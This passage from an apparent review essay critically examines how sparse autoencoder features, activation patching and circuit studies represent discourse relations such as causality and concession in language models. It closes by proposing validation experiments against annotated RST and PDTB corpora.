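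The check on GPT-4o's choices was more thorough. Three linguists judged 290 candidate features and agreed with GPT-4o on 279 (kappa = 0.92). GPT-4o accepted ten features that the linguists rejected and rejected one that they accepted, so the linguists were slightly stricter, although the paper describes them as more lenient. The agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o applied the criteria as a linguist would to the activation patterns it saw, but not that the same patterns would appear in ordinary text.

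In a control relevant to discourse, Jing and colleagues tested a feature for adversative relations, which "but" usually signals. It fired on 76 of 80 adversative sentences and on none of the 320 sequential, causal, parallel or conditional ones. However, a detector for "but" or its Chinese equivalents would have produced the same result unless the adversative sentences lacked connectives.

A deeper problem is that minimal pairs can't isolate a discourse relation, because the rules require each edit to remove the phenomenon but preserve the sentence's meaning and discourse context. Removing the relation would change the meaning. For example, deleting "because" from "The trial was cancelled because two sites had lost their data" leaves "The trial was cancelled. Two sites had lost their data." Readers still infer the cause, so only the connective has changed. A feature with a perfect FRC on such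 pairs could be detecting only the word "because".

Pairs of texts that test for a discourse relation should keep the connective (or its absence) constant while the relation changes. "Max fell. John pushed him." and "Max fell. John caught him." have the same syntax and no connective, but "John pushed him" gives the cause of the fall, while "John caught him" describes what happened next. A feature that distinguishes the two could still be responding to the word "pushed" rather than the relation, so the test would need many pairs with different verbs.

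Jing and colleagues also ran 50 English sentences through every layer and recorded which phenomena's features were most active. Morphology and basic syntax appeared in the earliest layers, and discourse markers were in the top ten for layers 9 to 16. The probes that Eichin and colleagues trained on a different model levelled off at a similar depth. For 24 phenomena that exist in both languages, the Chinese and English features overlapped more at the semantic and pragmatic levels than in morphology and syntax. A discourse-marker feature shared by both languages would be harder to explain as a detector for one particular word, so this result is worth repeating on annotated text.

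### Raising and removing the features

Jing and colleagues then changed the values of some of these features while the model wrote. They set a feature to 10 to enhance it or to 0 to ablate it, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent than in the unmodified output. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen features from the same layer. The text mentions six phenomena, but the published table lists five:

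| Phenomenon | Enhanced: chosen feature | Enhanced: random features | Ablated: chosen feature | Ablated: random features | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% | 46.9 |

The percentages are success rates, meaning more of the phenomenon after enhancement and less after ablation. The combined score compares each rate with its control:

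$$E_{\text{enh}} = \frac{P_{\text{chosen}} - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}}, \qquad E_{\text{abl}} = \frac{P_{\text{chosen}} - P_{\text{random}}}{P_{\text{chosen}}}$$

and then takes the harmonic mean. For causality, $E_{\text{enh}}$ is 0.12/0.80 = 0.15 and $E_{\text{abl}}$ is 0.04/0.40 = 0.10, which gives 0.12, or 12.0 on the scale in the table.

That is a small effect. Each condition had 50 trials, according to the paper, and with that many a gap as large as 32% against 20% would arise by chance about one time in six. (Every rate in the table is a multiple of 4%, as it would be with 25 trials. If there were only 25, the evidence is even weaker.) The judge's instructions for causality also mention the frequency of connectives such as "because" and "therefore", so even a clear effect might have meant only that the model used these words more. Only politeness showed a sizeable effect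 in both directions.

The simile score is hard to trust. Ablating the simile features worked less often than ablating random ones, so $E_{\text{abl}}$ is negative. The scoring rule replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value, so an effect in the wrong direction adds to the score. Applying the formula to the published rates also gives 7.6, not the reported 6.9.

The control rates range from 4% to 52%, though they should be close to 50% if changing random features had no systematic effect and the judge always picked one of the two texts. Jing and colleagues suggest that the interventions damage the text in general and that this confuses the judge. They describe the ablation control rates as typically above one half, but in the table only the rate for simile is. Some outputs are visibly damaged. Enhancing the past-tense feature, for example, made the model produce broken sentences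 full of past-tense verbs. When Jing and colleagues changed up to four simile or politeness features at once, enhancement succeeded less often and ablation more often, but the random controls followed the same trend, so adding features gave little beyond the general damage.

### Features that stay on across a passage

A discourse unit usually spans many tokens, while many SAE features respond to a single word. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) found dozens of features in one public SAE whose descriptions mention the word "the". They attribute this to the training method, which treats each token independently.

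Their alternative divides the dictionary in two. The first 20% of the features are "high-level" and must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone. The remaining 80% are "low-level" and fill in what is left. An extra term in the training loss then pushes the high-level features to stay steady from one token to the next:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\!\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\!\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

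Here $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level feature strengths on a token from text $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ is the list for the preceding token, $N$ is the number of texts in the batch, and $s$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The term is small if each token's features resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of tokens from other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could make adjacent tokens' features similar by activating the same features everywhere. A second term of the same form compares each preceding token with the current tokens of all the texts.

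To see what the features captured, Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on them for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Some probes used all the features, while others used only 1 to 20, following a method from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The main test texts were exam questions, labeled for topic (the question's subject, such as high school European history), context (which question a token came from), and part of speech (assigned by spaCy, an automatic tagger). The new SAEs clearly beat two standard designs on topic and context and lost little or nothing on part of speech.

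The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, but it gives numbers for variants of the method, tested with five-feature probes on Pythia. Replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy by 0.07 on topic and 0.10 on context, and raised it by 0.01 on part of speech. Comparing each token with a random earlier one, instead of the one just before it, raised context accuracy by 0.11 but lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.10. So training features to stay steady over longer ranges can reduce the local information they capture.

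None of the three labels is a discourse annotation. The context label is also very close to the training objective, since the loss already requires the features to tell texts apart. A feature could identify a question perfectly and carry no information about how its sentences relate. Steady features may even be poorly suited to representing discourse relations. In the trial passage, a concession feature should switch on when the third sentence begins to go against the first two, but the contrastive term penalizes such sudden changes. These SAEs seem better suited to finding where a new topic begins. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced four unrelated texts together, the most active features changed at the joins, though some continued firing into the next text.

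Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make a similar criticism of SAEs in more mathematical terms. The usual training objective adds up a separate sparsity penalty for each token. In probabilistic terms, this amounts to assuming that the features on different tokens are independent and that every position needs about the same number of them. Neither assumption held in the models they examined. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and the number of dimensions needed to describe activations grew over the course of a text.

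Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part, which an attention layer computes from earlier tokens, and a novel part, which a standard SAE encodes. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs.

Lubana and colleagues also tested it on the boundaries between events in a story, which is the closest any of these studies comes to discourse segmentation. GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with well-defined events. For every pair of tokens in a story, they measured the cosine similarity between the tokens' codes, meaning their full lists of feature strengths. The predictable codes were much more similar for tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Ordinary SAE codes and the novel codes showed generally low similarity even within an event.

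Distance could explain some of the higher similarity within events. In a story with three events of 40 tokens each, two tokens from the same event are on average about 14 tokens apart, and two tokens from different events are about 53 apart. Any code that drifts slowly will look more similar within events, wherever the boundaries are. The predictable code changes slowly by design, and the comparison as described doesn't match pairs by distance. A simple control would move every boundary by half an event and repeat the measurement. If the gap between within-event and between-event similarity stayed the same, the code would reflect position rather than events. Clustering the tokens without using the boundaries gave groups that corresponded to events, which is some evidence against the distance explanation, but the researchers judged that correspondence by eye.

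Even a successful control would apply to events as GPT-5 laid them out, not to boundaries marked by readers, and to the whole code rather than individual features. An RST corpus could supply human-marked boundaries at every scale from clauses to sections, and a researcher could then test which features change at them.

In a further experiment with 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's much more clearly than ordinary SAE codes did. Who is speaking is part of a dialogue's structure, and the chat format provides this label without an annotator. But the format also marks each turn, so the codes may partly reflect those markers.

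If Lubana and colleagues are right about the independence assumption, a standard SAE could lack a feature for a discourse relation that the model represents. A fair test of discourse features should therefore include at least one of these newer designs.

### "Discourse features" in machine-written text

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) ran machine-written and human-written text through Gemma 2 2B and public SAEs and looked for the features that best separated the two. They sorted the useful features into discourse, noise and style, and defined discourse features as those that capture long-range dependencies.

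Their grounds for the name are their own reading of the texts where a feature is strongest, a language model's description of the feature, and another description by GPT-4o of how the output changes under steering. They call two features in layer 16 discourse-level. For feature 8689, they observed activity on ideas that the text had already expressed in other words and on discussions of alternatives, and steering it upwards led to excessive use of synonyms. For feature 4645, the various methods gave these results:

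| Source of the description | Feature 4645 |
|---|---|
| Manual reading | long, lively stories made of common phrases, with no clear objective |
| Steering, described by GPT-4o | how assertively the text states its claims |
| Neuronpedia, a public site with automatic descriptions | keywords on diabetes |

These descriptions could each capture part of one unusual feature, but they can't all describe it well. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider their interpretation broader and more relevant than Neuronpedia's, but they have no external standard for judging which is better.

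Another problem is that feature 8689 may not represent repetition as such. The paper's main text lists it as very sensitive to sentence length, and an appendix lists it among the features that respond most to runs of more than three dots, a punctuation quirk of some of the data. A feature that depends on punctuation and length could fire on wordy, repetitive text because of those properties alone.

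Annotated corpora could directly test the interpretation that feature 8689 responds to restatements of an earlier point, because RST and PDTB both have a label for that discourse relation. If the interpretation is right, the feature should fire more in the second half of a restatement than in other units with the same length and punctuation. Feature 4645 has no obvious corresponding label.

### Do simpler directions detect concepts better?

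All of these studies begin with SAE features. If the aim is only to detect a category that already has a name, labelled examples can give a direction without an SAE. The simplest method, difference-in-means, subtracts the mean activation over examples without the category from the mean over examples with it. A token's score is the projection of its activation onto the resulting direction.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared this method with SAE features and other methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were automatic descriptions of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts containing each concept. The texts without the concept included harder cases, in which a related word appeared in a different sense. Testing a causal feature on the temporal "since" would pose the same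 kind of difficulty. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| Best SAE feature, chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that the description belongs to | 0.695 |

The bottom row matters most for validation. Each description came from a particular feature, and that feature detected the described concept poorly. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to search the dictionary, the average rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionaries often contained a good detector, but it was not the feature with the matching description. Much of the problem is in the descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic pipeline is biased towards single words and misses abstract concepts.

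A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, which makes the scores near the top less impressive. Most of the negative examples came from Gemma and all the positive ones from GPT-4o-mini, so part of the task may have been to recognize which model wrote a text, and word counts could help with that. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about the large gap between the two SAE rows than about the small gaps above them. When the researchers added thousands of negative examples, so that only about 1% of texts contained the concept, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same and SAE features still did badly.

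Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the source of the 113-task comparison mentioned earlier, found that SAE-based classifiers sometimes did better than the alternatives on a single task but had no consistent advantage. Zhang and McCoy trained some SAEs with an extra loss that tied features to particular combinations of word and role, and these matched the combinations better than ordinary SAEs did. They note that this is expected, since an ordinary SAE's training doesn't specify which features to learn.

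Kuznetsov and colleagues found the reverse, with classifiers on SAE features detecting machine-written text better than classifiers on the raw activations. But they summed the SAE features over all the tokens in a text and averaged the raw activations. Unlike an average, a sum grows with text length, which varied a great deal between the models that wrote the texts. This difference in method may partly explain their result.

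A probe or difference-in-means is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants a concession detector. An SAE feature is interesting because it is learned without labels. If one matched concession, that would suggest that concession is a natural category for the model and not just something a probe can be trained to extract. The supervised direction is still a useful benchmark. If difference-in-means reached an AUROC of 0.85 on implicit concessions and the best SAE feature reached 0.60, that would show that a single direction can separate the concessions fairly well and that the SAE failed to find it.

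### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that scores a whole SAE dictionary against the gold labels of an RST or PDTB corpus. The nearest is *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), which does something similar for parts of speech. It finds a compact group of features for each one, and the groups remain stable on held-out text from a treebank, a corpus annotated for grammar. Categories with open-ended membership, like nouns, need larger groups than closed ones. The features also partly track particular words, positions and annotation habits, and the paper recommends judging features against established categories and not only by their strongest examples. Discourse relations are more abstract than parts of speech, so a feature can more easily track something other than the relation itself.

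Computing power should not limit tests of SAE features on PDTB 3, which has 1.16 million tokens, since Lubana and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion. Public SAEs exist for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so these models would allow a direct test of features that already have descriptions, including feature 8689 and the adversativity and causality features from Jing and colleagues.

The experiment should cover cause, condition, elaboration, and contrast and concession as a single category, since the annotation schemes disagree about where contrast ends and concession begins. For each relation, the researcher would pick the best feature, layer and token position on one set of PDTB 3 articles, then freeze the choice and run four tests:

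| Test | Material | What a pure connective detector would do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature find explicit relations? | other PDTB 3 articles | score well |
| Does it separate two uses of one connective, such as "while" for contrast and for time? | other PDTB 3 articles | score at chance |
| Does it find relations without a connective? | DiscoGeM | score near chance |
| Does it work in other genres? | GDTB's corrected test set | score well on explicit relations only |

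The researcher should run the same four tests on a word list, a difference-in-means direction, a linear probe and an SAE trained on a model with random weights. The researcher could then use RST-DT to test whether the feature also works for relations between larger blocks of text, and could represent each block by averaging the vectors of its EDUs, as Chen and colleagues did.

The test sets are small but large enough to rule out chance, provided the feature is chosen before testing. If 50 of the 1,531 relations in GDTB's test set have a certain label, the standard deviation of an unrelated feature's AUROC is about 0.04 by the formula given earlier, so such a feature would be very unlikely to score above 0.6. Distinguishing a feature that scores 0.70 from a baseline that scores 0.67 would take far more examples.

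The researcher should also search in the other direction, starting with every feature whose existing description mentions a discourse relation and measuring how well it detects that relation. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that these features will often do much worse than the best feature in the dictionary. If so, the problem may be the descriptions rather than the dictionary, and better descriptions would help more than a better SAE. If the best feature also fails where difference-in-means succeeds, the next step would be to repeat the search with the SAEs from Bhalla and colleagues and with Temporal Feature Analysis, to test whether assuming that tokens are independent caused the failure.

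## Studies that intervene on discourse processing

Even a feature that passed every test in that experiment might have no effect on the model's output, so validating it would also require an intervention study. Two recent studies have intervened on how language models process discourse relations. Neither tested SAE features, but their methods would also work on them.

### Activation patching

Suppose a language model has to complete a sentence with one of two endings, "he goes to the canteen" or "the canteen is closed". After "Bob is hungry, so" the first ending fits better, and after "Bob is hungry, but" the second does. If the model chooses correctly both times, its internal activity must differ between the two prompts in a way that affects the choice. Activation patching is a way to find where:

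1. Run the model on the "so" prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the "but" prompt, but replace the activations of one part of the model with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the output moves from "the canteen is closed" towards "he goes to the canteen".
4. Repeat for other parts.

The usual measure is the logit difference $L$, which is the model's raw score for one ending minus its raw score for the other.

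Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying determines what an experiment tests. Restoring a part's original activations tests whether that part is sufficient to bring back the original behaviour, while disrupting it tests whether the part is necessary. If two parts both detect "but" and either is enough, disrupting only one will change nothing, although both are involved. Restoring only one will also change nothing if the model needs both. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts that matter.

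They also stress that patching can find only the parts of the model that process the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds parts that respond to which leader is named, but not parts that treat all leaders alike. In the canteen example, the prompts differ only in "so" and "but".

Models have too many connections between their parts for researchers to patch each one separately. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a connection from part $u$ to part $v$, the estimate is

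$$\text{effect} \approx (z_u^{\text{so}} - z_u^{\text{but}}) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u^{\text{so}}$ and $z_u^{\text{but}}$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the logit difference with respect to the input to $v$, measured on the "but" prompt. If patching would change a single number by 1.5 and the slope is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.6. The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that effects are linear, which is not always true.

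### Discursive circuits

The canteen example comes from *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025). Miao and Kan looked for circuits, small sets of connections that carry out a task, in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model from 2019. In their experiments, attribution patching was about a thousand times faster than activation patching.

Their task gives the model the first argument of a relation, a connective and two possible endings. The first argument and one ending come from an annotated corpus, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the other ending to fit a different connective. For instance, one PDTB item begins with an executive's resignation. With "however", the right ending is the original, in which he stays on as a director and consultant. With "so", the right ending is GPT-4o-mini's, which is about leadership challenges at the company.

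| Source of the originals | Relations | Items |
|---|---|---|
| PDTB | 13 | 11,843 |
| GDTB | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM's RST trees | 17 | 6,805 |
| STAC (SDRT) | 10 | 3,853 |
| Total | | 27,754 |

One of the researchers checked 40 of the generated endings and found them all valid. The same person wrote 65 endings by hand, and the circuits behaved similarly on those.

GPT-2 medium couldn't do the task without fine-tuning. Miao and Kan first fine-tuned it to tell a passage's real ending from a mismatched one. It then chose correctly for 46% of the original connectives and 58% of the substituted ones. A model that ignored the connective and preferred GPT-4o-mini's endings 58% of the time would score 42% and 58%, so the connective made very little difference at this stage. They then fine-tuned it on half of the PDTB items, which raised its accuracy to 80% for both kinds of connective. The circuits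 they found therefore belong to a model fine-tuned to choose endings by connective, and GPT-2 without that fine-tuning may process connectives differently.

To build a circuit for a relation, they averaged the estimated effects over 32 items and kept the 1,000 connections with the largest effects, positive or negative. They then patched activations from the original prompt into the altered one, starting with the most important connections, and measured faithfulness:

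$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{full}}} \times 100\%$$

Here $L$ is the score for the original ending minus the score for the alternative, and $L_{\text{full}}$ is the value of $L$ when the unmodified model reads the original prompt. About 200 connections were enough to reach a faithfulness of roughly 90%. Random sets of fewer than 200 connections had almost no effect. A circuit for another task, the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues used, levelled off near 50%.

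These percentages are easy to misread because faithfulness starts below zero, since the model prefers the alternative ending before any patching. Miao and Kan report average logit differences of 7.07 in favour of the original ending with the original connective, and 6.59 in favour of the alternative with the substituted one, which suggests a starting point of about −93%. A circuit that reaches 50% has covered roughly three quarters of the distance from there to the full model's score, and one that reaches 90% has covered about 95%. So the comparison circuit recovered much more of the full model's preference than "50%" suggests, and for two relations, conjunction and equivalence, it did as well as the discourse circuits or better.

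Part of the remaining gap may reflect the task's format rather than discourse. The name task has no list of endings to choose from, so its circuit may lack connections that the model needs for any multiple-choice question. A better comparison would keep the same two endings but replace the connective with an instruction such as "choose the first". The circuits for different relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, as we would expect if much of each circuit handled the format.

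Patching original activations into an altered prompt is also a fairly lenient test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish it from isolating a circuit, where the researcher runs the model on the original prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit. When the researcher instead patches a late part of the model, the restored activations already include the results of earlier processing, whether or not that processing belongs to the circuit. A small set of late connections could therefore restore the answer without including the steps that produced it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They conclude that faithfulness scores reflect the procedure as well as the circuit.

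Miao and Kan also asked which simpler linguistic abilities the discourse circuits draw on. They found circuits for antonyms, synonyms, negation, coreference (two expressions that refer to the same thing) and modality (words like "could" and "should"), and counted the connections each shared with the discourse circuits. The overlap was largest for modality and smallest for coreference, though coreference was relatively prominent in expansion relations such as elaboration. The connections unique to the discourse circuits ran mostly from layers 8–16 to layers 10–20.

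Overlap is weak evidence that two circuits do the same thing. In Miao and Kan's results, PDTB circuits that shared more connections were no better at doing each other's tasks (r = −0.007). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that low overlap can also mislead. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, changing only how common the input words were. The circuits looked different but largely worked on each other's inputs. A more direct test of whether concession depends on negation would be to disrupt the negation circuit and see whether the model gets worse at choosing endings after "however".

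The exact list of connections may also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the same input can produce a substantially different circuit. Miao and Kan averaged over five samples of items, so their result depends less on which items they drew, but all the items share one template.

They chose not to use SAEs because they wanted to understand how the whole model processes discourse rather than isolate local activity. Their circuits consist of connections between large components, each of which may carry many features. So a faithful circuit for concession isn't evidence that an SAE feature labelled "concession" is labelled correctly, but a researcher could test the label by using the same pairs of prompts to patch that feature alone.

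### Does transfer show a shared category?

Miao and Kan applied the circuits they had found with PDTB items to items from the other corpora. With about 200 connections, the PDTB circuits did nearly as well as circuits found on each corpus. They transferred least well to SDRT, where faithfulness was only 50% with 100 connections. Some of the failures involved game chat very different from PDTB's Wall Street Journal text, such as "yay!!!!!" followed by "I don't care who wins now". Miao and Kan suggest that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations across the frameworks.

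But to build the items, they first translated every framework's labels into PDTB's and gave each PDTB relation one standard connective. The 17 RST relations became nine PDTB relations, and the ten SDRT relations became eight. For example, SDRT's explanation and RST's cause, justification, evidence, motivation and comment all became PDTB's "reason", with the connective "because".

When a circuit for "reason" transfers from PDTB to RST, the model is usually still responding to "because", in the same template and after the same fine-tuning. Only the text around it has changed. The transfer shows that the circuit isn't limited to newspaper prose. But a circuit that responded only to "because" would transfer just as well, so the transfer doesn't show that the model treats PDTB's reasons and RST's justifications as the same category.

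Research on grammar offers a better design. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual position, as "what" does in "I know what the chef cooked". Several constructions work this way, including questions and clefts ("It was the soup that the chef cooked"). They learned an intervention on one construction and tested whether it had the predicted effect on another. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), they found evidence of a representation shared by seven constructions in Pythia 6.9B. The effects were stronger when the two sentences' subjects were both animate or both inanimate, so the intervention also carried something more specific than the shared structure.

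For discourse, a researcher could learn an intervention from pairs with "but" and "so", then apply it to pairs with "nevertheless" and "therefore". The next test could use AltLex phrases such as "this causes", which signal a relation without a standard connective. If the effect disappeared whenever the words changed, the circuit would be specific to connectives. If the effect weakened but persisted, the model would probably have both a shared category and a response to particular words. The researcher could then return to the original RST labels, for example to test whether an intervention learned on causes works as well on justifications, using a variety of wordings for both.

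### Able or unable

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, looked at two relations in newer models, the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The relations are causation ("John studied hard, so he passed the exam") and antithesis ("John studied hard, yet he failed the exam"). The model fills a gap with "able" or "unable". The right answer depends on both the connective and the first clause:

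| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| John did not study hard | unable | able |
| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

A negative verb like "breaks" reverses the answers, and "not" reverses them again. This strengthens the design, because a model that always chose "able" after "so" and "unable" after "yet" would answer only half of a balanced set correctly.

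ChatGPT generated 130 samples for training probes, and the researchers manually checked a further 30 for testing. None of the sentences came from an annotated corpus. LLaMA had an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80 with no worked examples in the prompt. The test set is so small that a few different answers would change these scores noticeably.

For each sentence, Bhattacharyya and Wein patched in activations from its counterpart, for instance from the "yet" version into the "so" version, one layer and one token at a time. They measured the effect as a share of the difference between the two versions:

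$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

$LD$ is the score for "able" minus the score for "unable". An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change $LD$, and 1 means that it moved $LD$ all the way to its value for the other version.

Patching at the connective changed the answer in early to middle layers but not in later ones. Patching a layer's whole output at the last token of the prompt had little effect until around layer 15 of 32, where it began to flip the answer. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the early and middle layers encode the relation that "so" or "yet" signals, the middle layers then combine it with the rest of the sentence, and the later layers mostly pass the decision on.

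The evidence that information moves from the connective to the last token by the middle layers is good, but the claim about relational meaning is less secure. In the earliest layers, the activations at "so" represent little more than the word itself, so replacing them with those for "yet" changes the answer in almost the same way as editing the prompt would. Part of the result at the last token is also expected, because the model predicts the next word from the final layer's output at that token. Replacing that output completely has to produce the other answer, so the informative part of the result is how early in the layers the answer flips.

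A simple control would be to patch activations between different words for the same relation, such as "yet" and "but". If an early layer represents only the word, its activations for the two words should differ, but a later layer that represents the relation should have similar activations for both. Comparing layers would help locate where the model goes from representing only the word to representing the relation, if it does.

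The balanced answers don't remove this problem, because "so" always signals causation and "yet" always signals antithesis. A model can solve the task by working out whether the first clause leads us to expect success, then keeping that expectation after "so" and reversing it after "yet". This is part of understanding a sentence and takes more than spotting the connective. But the experiment can't show whether the model would recognize the same relation without the connective.

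Bhattacharyya and Wein also used attribution patching to find the 1,000 most important connections. Prompts with and without worked examples shared 51% of these connections, but only 33.9% for sentences with negative verbs. Sentences with positive and negative verbs shared 60.8% when the prompt had no examples and 79.4% when it had two per class. They raise the possibility that the model uses different pathways for negative verbs. Given what Makou and colleagues found, it would be better to test whether the circuit for one kind of verb works on the other before drawing that conclusion.

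The interventions in both studies test how a model responds to a signal. Both studies also rely on text written by language models, so their results may be circular.

### Features that track a category without affecting the output

Patching a feature matters even when it fits the annotations almost perfectly. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, using small models trained on artificial languages. They had written the grammars themselves, so they knew the correct label for every token and had no annotator disagreement to account for.

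One language consisted of arithmetic with the operator first, such as "plus 3 times 2 4". To write a valid string, a model must keep track of how many expressions are still missing. After "plus 3 times 2", for instance, one is missing. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the model's activations and found a feature that was active when exactly one more expression was needed (correlation 0.97). In a model trained on a simple fragment of English, they found a feature for adjectives (correlation 0.985) and one for adverbs (0.999).

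They then fixed these features at chosen values while the model wrote. If the arithmetic feature controlled when the model stopped, a high value should have made it write one more expression and finish. But when they gave it strings that needed four, one, two and eight more expressions, the model wrote exactly that many, whether they set the feature to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum. Setting the adjective feature to 11 different values had essentially no effect on the proportion of adjectives in the text or on how much of it was grammatical.

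The arithmetic model wrote valid strings more than 99% of the time, so it must have kept track of the count. Perhaps other features carried the same information, and the model could still use those when Menon and colleagues changed this one. Or the feature might reflect the count without being part of the process that uses it. In both cases, a feature with a correlation of 0.97 would pass any of the matching tests described earlier but would be unreliable for controlling or monitoring the model.

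These were two-layer models of very simple languages, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that natural language could bring complications. But there is similar evidence from language models, although some SAE features in large models, such as Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature, do have clear effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the coefficients that researchers can use to select features for a task with the measured effects of slightly raising or lowering those features. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects, and 21% to 50% of them, depending on the model, had the opposite sign. Attribution scores predicted the effects much better, so a researcher with many candidate features for concession could use attribution to decide which ones to patch.

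Menon and colleagues also tried to make SAEs learn features that matter to the model. They added a term to the training loss that takes two tokens from a sequence, blends their feature strengths, and penalizes the SAE if the model's resulting output differs from the same blend of the two original outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \left\| g(\lambda h_1 + (1-\lambda) h_2) - \left[\lambda g(h_1) + (1-\lambda) g(h_2)\right] \right\|^2$$

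Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two tokens' feature strengths, $g$ is the rest of the computation up to the model's output, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs changed the output predictably, although the text quickly became ungrammatical as the effect grew.

The method found no such features for the arithmetic language. Menon and colleagues think this is because the method favours features with a fixed effect on the next word. In their grammar, for example, a noun always follows an adjective. A concession is more like the count than like an adjective, because its implications for the next word depend on everything that came before. Finding discourse features might therefore require a different method.

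### An intervention on implicit relations

An experiment that goes beyond connectives has to change the relation in passages that have no connectives. Miao and Kan tried something close to this. They had GPT-4o-mini write 100 pairs of statements with no stated relation, in the style of "Girls like math. Boys like sports." They then disrupted each circuit with activations from an unrelated sentence. Disrupting the comparison circuits changed the output fastest, after about 50 connections, which they take as evidence that the model may be biased towards reading the pairs as contrasts. But no one had annotated how people read these pairs. The comparison circuits might also matter more for every passage, which the study could have tested with passages that readers agree are not contrasts.

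Writers often include a connective because the relation would be unclear without it, so deleting connectives from explicit examples is a risky way to create implicit ones. In *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, Liu, Wan and Strube (2024) removed the connectives from 100 explicit PDTB 2 relations and had two trained students label what was left. The new label differed from the original for 37 of them. Some of these differences are probably ordinary disagreement, since the students' kappa with each other was 0.73. But when a classifier trained on passages without connectives was given the connective, its prediction also changed for about 30% of explicit relations, compared with only 5% of implicit ones.

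A cleaner approach is to keep the two related sentences the same and let an earlier sentence determine how they relate:

> John wanted to knock Max over. Max fell. John pushed him.

> John only attacked people who were already on the ground. Max fell. John pushed him.

In the first passage the push causes the fall, and in the second the push comes after the fall. Several annotators who know nothing about the features should label each passage, and the researcher should keep only passages on which nearly all of them agree. The model then completes "The first thing that happened was the" with "push" or "fall". The answer depends on how the model relates the two sentences, since no connective indicates the answer.

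The researcher would patch one candidate feature at the end of "John pushed him", where the recent words are identical in both passages. Patching between these two passages isn't enough, because the feature might just carry details of the first sentence, such as John's intentions. The patched value should also come from a different story with the same ambiguity. Three possible explanations of the feature then make different predictions:

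| Source of the patched value | Feature for the relation | Detector for connectives | Feature for details of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same story, other relation | answer changes | no change | answer changes |
| Different story, other relation | answer changes | no change | no change |
| Different story, same relation | no change | no change | no change |

A feature for the order of events would lead to the same predictions as a feature for the relation. To tell them apart, the researcher would need a second set of passages in which the order stays the same and only the causal link changes. For example, "The lights went out. Tom dropped the vase." could follow either "Tom was terrified of the dark" or "Tom had been smashing china all evening". The question would then be whether the darkness made Tom drop the vase.

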